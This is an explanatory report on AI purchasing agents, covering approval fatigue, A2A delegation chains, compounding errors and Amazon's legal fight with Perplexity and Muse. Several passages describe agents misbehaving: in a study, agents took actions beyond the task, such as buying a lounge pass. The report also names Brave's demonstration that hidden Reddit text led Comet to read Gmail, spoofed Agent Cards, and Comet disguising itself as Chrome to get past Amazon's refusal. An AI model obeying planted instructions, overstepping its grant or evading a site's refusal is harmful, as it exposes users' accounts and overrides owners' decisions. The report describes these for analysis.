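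An agent could fill some gaps in its instructions by learning about its principal. If it read the messages of a buyer who had asked for a pushchair, it might learn of a new baby. But the buyer may not want the agent to read private messages to choose a pushchair. An agent can thus get closer to what its principal wants by taking more authority than the principal gave it.

A right to return the goods may protect the buyer better than a longer instruction, because it covers faults that nobody thought of. AP2's first version let the buyer require that a purchase be refundable, but the current version has no standard limit for this.

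### Does asking the person help?

An agent can also ask the buyer before it pays. Under AP2, a merchant that isn't sure what the buyer wants can require the buyer to return and approve the purchase, but merchants have little reason to risk losing a sale, so in practice the agent usually has to ask.

Yan tested how well people answer an agent's requests for permission. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent that attempted 18 actions during a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group had to approve or refuse each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the person. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

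| | Ask every time | Model decides when to ask | Person's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Even people whose approval was needed for every action let 40% of the unrequested ones through. The share is this high partly because Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm the flight as unrequested. Many travellers would consider that call helpful, and 30 of the 34 people in this group approved it. Without it, the share falls to 32%. People may also have been less careful because no real money or private data was at stake.

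The people who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because they put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The experiment can't show why they approved more than the other groups, but they may have felt that their rules already protected them.

Eighteen requests in a few minutes are also too few to show what happens after weeks of them. The best evidence on that comes from programmers, whose agents may ask for approval hundreds of times in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as the state in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably harmless,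 so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

Hyrax reports from Anthropic's data that people in a test stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic reviewer stopped 89%. Anthropic sells the reviewer, so it has an interest in this result, and a high catch rate is useful only if the reviewer doesn't also block a lot of harmless work. But people stopped so few dangerous commands that approval requests can't be the main defence against them.

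Some people stop reading an agent's requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and people's files and links 80 of them to automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31 reports, the request didn't explain what the command would do. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, is approving whatever that file contains.

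Companies haven't found a good balance between interrupting users and giving them too little control. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in early summer 2026, most either asked for permission very often or relied on an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

### How often an agent should ask

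A request for approval is worth making if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *t*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *c* the chance that the person notices, *L* the loss if nobody does and *t* the cost of the interruption. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a $145 pushchair is useless to the buyer, and a 60% chance that the buyer would notice. Asking then saves $4.35 on average. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each request, which costs 7 cents at $30 an hour. On these numbers, an agent should ask about almost every purchase.

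But *c* falls as requests pile up. If the buyer notices only 5% of mistakes, the same question saves 36 cents. Every trivial request therefore makes the important ones less useful, an effect not counted in the eight seconds. The seller may also accept another offer while the agent waits for a sleeping buyer to answer.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) finds that software can substantially cut the number of permission decisions people have to make by predicting their answers. However, Salerno, Gao and colleagues warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. A program that learns from a tired person's approvals will approve too much. They also recommend separating refusal of one action from refusal of a whole approach. For example,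 a buyer who rejects a pushchair because of its colour may still want to buy from the same seller.

It also matters when an agent asks for approval. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents at that time let the person inspect only the finished result. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in that study preferred to check partway through. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may give them more to disagree with. Either way, a plan lets them correct the agent before it does the work.

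The agent could show the buyer its shortlist of pushchairs on Monday evening, with photographs, total prices, delivery dates and return terms. It could also ask how old the child is. The buyer could answer that evening, and the answer would rule out the lightweight pushchair.

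## How agents find one another and pass work on

Suppose the private seller agrees to sell the pushchair for $125 if the buyer arranges collection. The buyer's agent has $25 and four days left to get it delivered. It finds a delivery company's agent, which accepts the job and passes the driving to a courier firm's agent. A delegation chain forms when an agent passes part of its task to another agent, which may pass it on again. The buyer chose the first agent in this chain but may never hear of the courier firm's agent.

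### How A2A works

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard way for one agent to find another and ask it to do a task. Google published it in April 2025. According to Ghumare's guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), the protocol's rules settled in March 2026 with version 1.0, and in August the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also looks after MCP and publishes the guide.

A2A starts with the Agent Card, a file in which an agent's operator describes it. The delivery company's card might contain this:

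```
Agent Card (abridged)
  name:      Delivery booking agent
  provider:  the delivery company
  skill:     Collect and deliver items up to 25 kg
  example:   "Collect a folded pushchair by Friday"
  address:   where to send requests, and in what format
  sign-in:   OAuth
  updates:   live connection yes, notifications no
```

The exchange then goes like this:

1. The buyer's agent fetches the card from a fixed address on the delivery company's site and signs in.
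2. It sends a message describing the job.
3. The delivery agent may simply reply, for example to a question about prices. For anything longer it creates a task with its own ID and a state, at first "submitted" and then "working".
4. If it needs to know whether the pushchair folds, it changes the state to "input required" and asks. The buyer's agent answers, quoting the task ID.
5. The buyer's agent follows the task by asking for its state from time to time or by keeping a connection open. Some agents can also send notifications.
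6. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Nobody can reopen it, so a change of plan after that needs a new task.
7. The delivery agent returns the result as an "artifact", here a booking confirmation with a tracking number.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* keeps results separate from messages because an agent that loses its connection may miss some messages. For example, a delivery agent that mentions a new collection time only in a status message can't assume the buyer's agent received it.

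When one agent passes work to another, neither sees the other's model, tools or plan. This lets companies work together without revealing how their systems operate. But *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also makes it harder to trace mistakes and assign blame.

### Calling a tool and hiring an agent

With MCP, an agent calls a tool, which has no aims of its own. A delivery-price tool, for example, takes two postcodes and a weight and returns a price. A delivery company's agent, by contrast, can ask questions, refuse the job, suggest another day or choose a subcontractor, and it acts for the company, which wants to be paid more.

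The protocol alone doesn't show whether an agent is dealing with a tool or another agent. A company can put an agent behind an MCP server, so that a call to a tool named `book_delivery` leads that agent to make many decisions the caller can't see. The buyer's agent should then treat the tool as another company's agent, even though the request is formatted as a tool call.

### Finding an agent

In *DNS for AI Discovery*, Mozley, Williams and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations an agent may face when looking for help, from easiest to hardest: both the company and the specific agent to contact are known, only the company is known, or only the kind of help needed is known.

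Agent Cards deal well with the first situation. For the second, Mozley and colleagues propose DNS-AID, which uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the system that turns names such as example.com into network addresses. A company adds records for its agents under its own domain name, and other agents look them up there. This requires no central register, and existing DNS security can show that no one has altered the records. In May, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched a project to develop DNS-AID. Its members include Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Infoblox, and working software was available at launch.

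In the third situation, the buyer's agent needs someone who can move a pushchair across town by Friday and has no company in mind. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 systems and finds no standard way to search for an agent by what it can do. Several directories offer such a search, but they describe agents in incompatible formats. The A2A Registry, a public list of agents, can only be searched by hand.

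A standard for finding agents may take a while. The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the charter of a working group approved in October, leaves out searching the wider internet, ranking agents and judging whether to trust them. The *ARD Specification*, a separate document, defines a search service for agents and tools. Whoever runs a popular service of this kind will decide which delivery company appears first, which could affect which one is hired, because models often favour particular positions in a list. The companies also write the cards that describe their own agents. Ghumare advises them to treat the examples on a card almost as advertising copy, because other agents read them when choosing whom to hire.

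A card is text from a stranger, so it can contain a prompt injection. An attacker can also copy a trusted company's card and change only the address where requests are sent. Version 1.0 sets out how to sign a card so that readers can detect such changes, but Ghumare stresses that a valid signature does not show that the organisation behind it should be given the work.

It is hard to say how many agents use A2A. Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support it, while Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only five of 22 AI firms use it. The directory *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers that publish a card, of which 258 follow the specification. A published card doesn't show that another agent has ever passed work to the provider.

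### What has to survive each step

By the time the courier's agent gets the job, two other agents have put it into their own words. Six things have to reach it:

| What must survive | On the pushchair errand | What can happen if it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A newborn will use the pushchair straight away | The frame arrives on Friday and the seat on Monday |
| Limits | Only the driver's firm may have the buyer's address | Every courier asked for a price gets the address |
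| Budget | $25, including every agent's fee | Each agent treats the whole $25 as its own to spend |
| Deadline | At the buyer's door by 6 p.m. on Friday | The driver collects the pushchair at 6 p.m. on Friday |
| Right to cancel | The buyer can cancel until the driver collects | The seller backs out and the driver turns up anyway |
| Record of who asked | The buyer, through two agents | The seller can't tell the driver from a thief |

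Some of these details should change as the task is passed on. If the delivery agent keeps $7 of a $25 limit, it has to pass on a limit of $18. If it then makes firm bookings with two couriers in case one drops out, it may owe $36. It might also ask for delivery by noon, to leave time for a second attempt. The purpose and the record of who asked should stay the same.

A2A has a standard request for cancelling a task, though the specification doesn't guarantee that it will work. The buyer's agent can cancel only the task it gave the delivery agent, which then has to cancel the courier. Agents usually pass on the purpose, budget and deadline as ordinary text in a message, which the next agent may shorten or reword.

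The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how Eon, a cloud data company, moved three specialised agents out of its assistant in 2026 and connected them through A2A. The protocol didn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. Eon says it would choose A2A again. It owned all the agents, so it could add the missing information itself, whereas the buyer, the delivery company and the courier would first have to agree on how to add it.

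Requests for permission can travel back up the chain. Suppose the courier's agent needs the entry code for the buyer's building. It marks its task as "authorisation required", the delivery agent does the same, and the request reaches the buyer's agent and then the buyer. The code should go to the courier by a separate route, because every agent in the chain can read what it passes on. Ghumare adds that permission given for one request doesn't cover the agent's next one.

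Permissions should also shrink at each step. The courier needs an address and a time, so the delivery agent has no reason to pass on its access to the buyer's marketplace account. Google researchers described a suitable kind of token, the macaroon, in 2014. Anyone who holds one can add a restriction, such as "this address only" or "until Friday". The new signature is computed from the old one and the added restriction, so the next holder can't remove that restriction. Like a signed mandate, though, a macaroon can enforce the buyer's limits but can't ensure that an agent serves the purpose behind them.

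### A framework for delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), published in February by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a framework for how agents should find one another and pass work on. The paper reports no experiments with the framework.

An agent first splits the task. Tomašev and colleagues want it to keep splitting until someone can check the result of each part, a rule they call "contract-first decomposition". "Get the pushchair here" might become "collect it from the seller" and "hand it to the buyer", each with a photograph and a time as proof. Very small jobs aren't worth the overhead of delegating, so the agent should do them itself.

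In the next stage, matching, the agent advertises each part of the task in an open market, where other agents or people bid for it. The agent weighs price against speed, privacy and the risk of failure. The contract covers how often the winning bidder reports, the financial penalty for failure and the compensation if the customer cancels.

Monitoring can mean checking only the result or following the work as it happens. When work passes down a chain of agents, the buyer's agent often can't watch the courier, since the delivery company may not want to reveal which courier it uses. The delivery company's agent would therefore monitor the courier and send signed reports back up the chain. The buyer's agent then has to judge how well the delivery company's agent monitors others.

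The framework offers four ways to verify work: direct inspection, an outside auditor, a vote among several agents and cryptographic proofs. A cryptographic proof can show that a program ran correctly on certain data without revealing the data, but it can't confirm a physical event, such as the delivery of a pushchair to the right address.

Trust depends partly on reputation, the public record of an agent's past work. Each customer decides how much trust a particular job requires, and an agent with a short record gets a lower spending limit and closer supervision. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy jobs, and that one operator could create many false identities that praise one another. They suggest signed references for particular skills, which would help more against agents that pick easy jobs than against false identities.

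| Part of the framework | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Agents divide up tasks as their models see fit | Splitting until every part can be checked |
| Matching | Agent Cards and several incompatible directories | An open market with signed bids |
| Monitoring | Task states, reported by the next agent in the chain | Signed reports about agents further down |
| Verification | A2A lets an agent declare its own task complete | Proof agreed in advance, with payment held until it arrives |
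| Trust | Signed cards | Work records that follow an agent between markets |
| Permissions | Tokens that holders can only narrow | Support for them throughout the agent protocols |

The rule about splitting tasks is the best idea in the framework and the hardest to follow. It works for software, where an agent can test each part, but choosing a good pushchair for a particular family doesn't break down into parts that a stranger could verify.

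Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an agent may pass on any request its safety rules don't forbid, acting as an "unthinking router". They want agents to stop and question an ambiguous request even when it breaks no rule. But if those questions go to the buyer, they add to approval fatigue.

### How errors add up

If a chain has *n* steps and each works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chain works with probability *p*ⁿ. When each step works 95% of the time, a four-step chain works 81% of the time (0.95⁴) and a ten-step chain works 60% of the time. For a four-step chain to work 95% of the time, each step has to work 98.7% of the time.

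In practice, errors at different steps are correlated because the steps share causes. A wrong address on the listing will cause trouble for both the delivery agent and the courier. This correlation can raise the chain's average success rate. Suppose a chain has four steps, and each works 99% of the time on nine errands in ten but only 59% of the time on the tenth, more awkward errand. Each step still averages 95%, but the chain succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 81% if errors were independent. The failures are concentrated in the awkward errands, of which only 12% succeed.

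If each of four steps fails 5% of the time, the chain succeeds at least 80% of the time, even when failures share a cause, because its failure rate can't exceed the sum of theirs. The greater danger is that the steps are less than 95% reliable when chained together. Developers usually measure an agent's reliability with clear instructions, but an agent in a chain gets whatever the previous one wrote. If muddled instructions lower the last two steps to 85%, and failures are independent, the chain succeeds only about 65% of the time.

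Checking can recover much of the loss. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the errors at each step, never rejects good work, and has the agent redo a faulty step once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 98.8% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time. If the checker catches only 20% of errors, the chain's success rate is 85%. Using the 80% checker once, at the end, would give 94%, provided that someone can redo the whole errand. That is harder after a driver has left the pushchair at the wrong house than after an agent has made a mistake on a booking form.

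A checker may well miss an agent's errors if both run on similar models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were especially similar among the more accurate models, even those from different companies. A courier's receipt or a photograph of the right front door is therefore better evidence of a delivery than a second model's opinion.

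### What goes wrong in experiments

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in records of agents working in teams, mostly on programming and mathematics. It sorts them into three groups: badly designed roles and instructions, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking. Some agents held back information that another needed, or ignored what another had told them. One team wrote a chess program and approved it after superficial checks, although it didn't enforce the rules of chess. A delivery agent would make the same mistake if it accepted a "delivered" status without checking the location.

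Messages also deteriorate when models keep rewriting them. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed and colleagues had models translate texts into other languages and back many times. Distortions built up along the chain, although careful prompting reduced them. Agents that delegate work usually summarise it rather than translate it, but summarising gives them similar chances to drop a detail.

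*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations. By the researchers' measure, agents that worked separately without checking one another amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. On financial analysis, which agents can divide up and work on at the same time, a coordinated team did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

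Companies have since replaced the models in all these experiments, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes at each step. The agents also worked for the same principal, so the experiments leave out conflicts of interest, such as a delivery agent that picks the courier paying it the highest commission.

### Would one capable agent be enough?

These results support the objection that a chain is unnecessary if one good agent can do the whole job. Every handover takes time, costs money and gives the agents another chance to lose something. Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that extra agents brought little or no benefit once a single agent could do about 45% of a task, a level that better models will reach on more tasks.

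Teams still help when the work divides well. Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90% on its own test of research tasks. But the team processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic found that the amount of text explained most of the differences in performance on a related test. A single agent allowed to process as much text as the team might have closed much of the gap.

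The objection is strongest for chains inside one company, where a developer can merge the agents, and much weaker when work crosses between companies. However capable the buyer's agent becomes, the courier firm won't let it assign drivers, and the firm's own agent will have to answer to the firm.

An agent can sometimes cross that boundary without another agent on the other side. If the courier firm offers an ordinary booking tool, the buyer's agent can call it directly, enter the deadline in the "deliver by" field and save the delivery agent's $7 fee. But it would then have to compare couriers itself, and find another one on Friday afternoon if the driver didn't turn up.

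## Whether a site may turn away a person's agent

The buyer's agent can use a courier firm's booking tool only if the firm allows it. Some companies don't want other people's agents on their sites. Amazon spent much of 2026 in court trying to keep out Perplexity's Comet, and in September it blocked Meta's Muse.

Each side of the dispute has a reasonable claim. One side holds that people may use any tool to do what they may do themselves. Someone buying a pushchair on Amazon may use a screen reader or a browser that fills in the address, so they should be allowed to use an agent too. The other side holds that site owners may decide how others use their property. They pay for the computers the site runs on, and a shopkeeper who lets customers in hasn't agreed to let in everything they bring.

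People who build browsers tend to favour the first claim. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, quotes a W3C design principle that puts users' needs first whenever a trade-off is necessary. But that principle guides the designers of web standards and doesn't bind shops. The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas also make a case for access, in *Why Can't Your AI Agent Book a Flight?* Flights are a good example, because comparing fares, baggage fees and connections across several sites is tedious for a person but would be easy for an agent if the sites admitted it.

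### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't welcome in Amazon's store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Comet accessed the store anyway and presented itself as Google Chrome. HaystackID, a company that manages evidence for lawsuits, says Amazon approached Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025 and on October 31 sent a formal demand to stop. Amazon sued on November 4. Perplexity responded with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation".

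Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without permission or beyond the permission it had, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found that customers' permission probably wasn't enough, because Amazon had refused permission. The order barred Perplexity's agents from customers' accounts and told the company to destroy the data it had collected through them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order before it was due to start on March 17, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay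 on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. On August 4, three judges of that court cancelled the order, so it never took effect.

Their decision depended on how Comet's assistant works:

1. Comet runs on the customer's computer. It requests a page from Amazon and displays it, like any other browser.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the customer's instructions.
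3. Perplexity's servers reply with an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the browser sends any new request to Amazon.

McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) wrote *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* on behalf of that digital rights group, Mozilla and three other organisations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the court took its clearest account of the agent's design from this brief. In that design, Perplexity's computers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

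The court held that accessing a computer means entering it, and that the customer had done so. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains why the judges rejected the argument that Perplexity had entered through the assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the assistant is only a tool. The judges also had to read any ambiguity in the defendant's favour, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. Amazon's reading could have made it a crime for customers to send the assistant to their own accounts.

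Even if the assistant is a tool, it may be Perplexity's tool rather than the customer's. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers direct each step, and a company can use software it controls to break into a computer. The deciding fact was that every request to Amazon came from the customer's own machine.

The same court's decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) had seemed to favour Amazon. Power's service brought people's social media accounts together. It used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent and kept doing so after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook, and Chesney followed that reasoning.

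The August judges left the 2016 decision in place but found that it didn't settle the new case. The earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had mostly discussed permission. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. The judges also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a case about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user. Comet's assistant does much more than that extension, but neither product's maker contacted the site directly from its own servers.

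Amazon had little evidence of lasting harm. It argued that Perplexity's assistant might not pick the best product or price, but the judges found this abstract. Amazon's expert also couldn't fully reproduce the security risks it described. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the judges warned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

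Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing mainly that the three judges had applied the wrong standard when they reviewed Chesney's decision (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court turned Amazon down on September 10. The lawsuit continues before Chesney because the appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

### What the ruling leaves open

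The court interpreted two laws as they apply to one product, and wrote that it was not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Rijo's summary that retailers now face agents that "no statute lets them bar" therefore overstates the ruling.

According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Contract claims can be effective. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that copying publicly available pages didn't break the CFAA, but the company then won its claim that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages. Amazon could also try trespass to chattels, an old claim for interference with someone's movable property, which American courts have extended to servers.

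Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who use forbidden agents. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, finds nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon has closed any because of Comet, which is understandable, since those users are paying customers. But the ruling makes customers a more obvious target. In comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could face serious legal claims if they don't check each site's terms before they visit.

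The court also left open how the law treats an agent that runs on its maker's computers. Muse and ChatGPT's agent both run this way, so their makers' machines contact the shop directly. Cooley expects these agents to carry more legal risk than Comet. But a customer who orders a pushchair is doing the same thing through Muse as through Comet, so it would be strange for the law to treat only one of the two companies as hacking.

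Wu therefore proposes a different test, based on whose task the agent is carrying out. If the task is the user's, the law should presume that the company running the agent shares the user's permission, wherever the company's computers are. The company would lose that protection if it used the visit for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product.

Goldman mentions a precedent that supports this. Cablevision, a cable company, let customers record programmes remotely on video recorders kept on its own premises. A court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button.

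Wu's test is harder to apply than the court's because a shop can't see what the user told the agent. Wu replies that the shop can examine the requests it receives and demand other records during a lawsuit. That would be slow and expensive for a small shop. Still, Wu's test depends on something that matters to both sides, whereas a company can satisfy the court's test by moving software from a data centre to a laptop.

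### Amazon's block on Muse

Ten days after the court refused the rehearing, Amazon began to block Meta's AI agent, Muse. It told users that "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent" broke the terms they had agreed to (Afreen, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts*). Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse altogether (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*).

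Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would use the store, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that Muse appeared to capture customers' passwords. An Amazon spokesperson argued that such services should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate."

Meta bases its case on the user's consent, saying that Muse works for the user and buys only what the user has authorised. It also says that Muse can't see passwords or card details. Maruccia (2026), in *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, thinks that Amazon's account partly contradicts this. Both companies may be right, because Meta holds the passwords to other companies' sites but keeps them in secure storage that the AI model can't read.

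The August ruling limits Amazon's power to sue Perplexity under two laws, but doesn't oblige Amazon to serve anyone's agent. In practice, Amazon can refuse, without a court's help, any agent it can recognise.

*Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) contrasts Amazon with Shopify, which welcomed Muse. Other large sellers fall between the two.

| Company | Policy towards customers' agents |
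|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse and went to court over Comet, but expects to work with outside agents eventually |
| eBay | Since February 2026, has forbidden automated tools without its permission, including "buy-for-me" agents and orders placed without human review |
| Walmart | Lets Muse look for deals through its own Agent Gateway, and helped launch the Personal Agent Protocol |
| Home Depot | Endorsed Google's Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026 |
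| Shopify | Welcomes Muse and provides agent interfaces for the shops it hosts |

All five companies want to choose which agents they deal with, and they disagree mainly about how many to accept. Walmart and Shopify admit agents through interfaces they control, and can change the terms later. Home Depot supports a protocol, but that doesn't commit it to serving an agent that arrives unannounced on its ordinary pages. eBay's rule allows agents that eBay approves.

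### The reasons for refusing

**Security.** A malicious page can make an agent misuse an account it is logged in to. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser maker, in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page. Instructions hidden on the page led Comet to fetch email from the user's Gmail and allowed the attacker to take over the user's Perplexity account. Shopifreaks' *Latest E-commerce News & Updates* (2026) lists a flaw in Muse, since repaired, that let any app on a Mac hijack the assistant and the accounts connected to it.

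Educated Guesswork replies that every browser has security flaws, and that Amazon doesn't sue the makers of other browsers. An attacker who could control someone's browser would usually have better uses for it than buying things on Amazon. This reply slightly underrates the problem, because attacking an agent can take much less effort than attacking a browser. But the danger varies from one agent to another. It justifies asking for safeguards, such as the customer's approval before payment, and blocking an agent with an unfixed flaw. Amazon could also remove malicious text from its own listings, which would protect customers whichever agent they used.

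**Fraud.** When Muse logs in from Meta's cloud, the shop sees an unfamiliar computer using a customer's password, much as it would if a thief were logging in. If the shop blocks every such login, it stops some thieves but also many honest customers. Signed requests would let the shop distinguish the agents of known companies from the rest, so Amazon has a good case for requiring agents to identify themselves.

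A site has a weaker case for requiring agents to identify themselves if it then refuses those that do. Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity declined to send a name that would have let Amazon recognise and block its Comet assistant. Educated Guesswork adds that browsers have imitated one another for years because sites discriminate between them. Chrome's identifying text, for example, includes the words "Mozilla" and "Safari". But browsers do this to get pages that work properly, whereas Comet's disguise also got it past a company that had explicitly refused it.

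**Server load.** Each page costs the site's owner a little to serve, and an agent can open far more pages than a person. But agents are only a small share of traffic in HUMAN's data, so they are unlikely to seriously burden a company of Amazon's size. A small shop could suffer more from a badly designed agent that reloads a page all night. Either business can deal with the problem by limiting requests per minute, without having to identify who or what is making them.

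**Lost advertising.** Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, according to Maruccia, or about a tenth of its revenue. Sellers pay to appear near the top of its search results, and an agent that skips sponsored products makes those places less valuable. Perplexity argued in its appeal that Amazon wanted to "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

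People have no duty to look at advertisements, and many ignore them. But Amazon is free to change its prices if advertising stops covering part of its costs. It could charge agents a commission or a fee, and customers could then decide whether the convenience was worth paying for. Amazon would also keep some of its advertising income. Agents, like people, tend to favour products in certain positions, so sellers might go on paying for those positions, which would be profitable for Amazon but bad for the agents' users.

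A shop loses contact with customers who use an agent. It normally learns from what people look at and uses this to recommend other products, but if they shop through Muse, Meta learns it instead. EMARKETER reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has also complained that agents lack customers' shopping history and often get prices and delivery dates wrong. That criticism applies to agents that work from copied product data, but not to Comet, which opens the live page in the customer's own account.

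Losing contact is a more serious worry than losing advertising, because it also affects shops that sell no advertising. A small shop that gets most of its orders through Muse would depend on Meta much as many sellers now depend on Amazon, and Meta could start charging to send it customers. But a shop that refuses agents may miss potential customers. In November 2025, Amazon told two more of OpenAI's programs to stay away, although they help ChatGPT answer about 50 million shopping questions a day, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Keeping information from AI systems can also make a shop's service worse for people. Afreen reports that since July 2026 Amazon's confirmation emails have left out product names and pictures, for fear that rival AI systems will collect them.

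### When refusal suppresses a rival

One of Amazon's own shopping assistants, Buy for Me, buys goods from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. Wu points out that Amazon is therefore asking for a veto that other shops could use against it. Perplexity argued in court that Amazon was trying to stifle competitors to promote its own AI tools.

Companies can usually choose whom they do business with, even for selfish reasons. Competition law limits this freedom for companies that dominate a market, more so in Europe than in the United States. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google could be abusing its position by keeping another company's app out of Android Auto, its system for car displays. The court gave weight to the fact that Google had built the system for other companies' apps as well as its own.

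The European Commission's inquiry into WhatsApp applies similar ideas to Meta's refusal of rival AI chatbots. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from January 2026, but kept its own assistant, Meta AI. An airline could still use AI to answer its passengers' questions, but an AI company couldn't offer its chatbot as the main service. Meta argued that the chatbots strained a system designed for other purposes, and that people could reach them in many other ways.

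The Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025. In February 2026 it told Meta that, in its preliminary view, the exclusion broke competition rules, and that it intended to impose temporary measures. Shopifreaks' *Meta News & Updates* (2026) lists a later EU order to Meta in favour of rival chatbots. That year, Meta both defended its right to exclude other companies' AI from WhatsApp and sent Muse into other companies' shops.

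The WhatsApp case doesn't show that Amazon must admit Muse. ChatGPT reached WhatsApp's users through an interface for businesses, whereas Muse uses Amazon on a customer's behalf. A regulator would also have to establish that Amazon dominates some market and that shutting out agents harms competition in it. Buyers can get most pushchairs elsewhere, but they have less choice when they want something that only Amazon's sellers stock, or when they have already paid for a year of Amazon's fast delivery.

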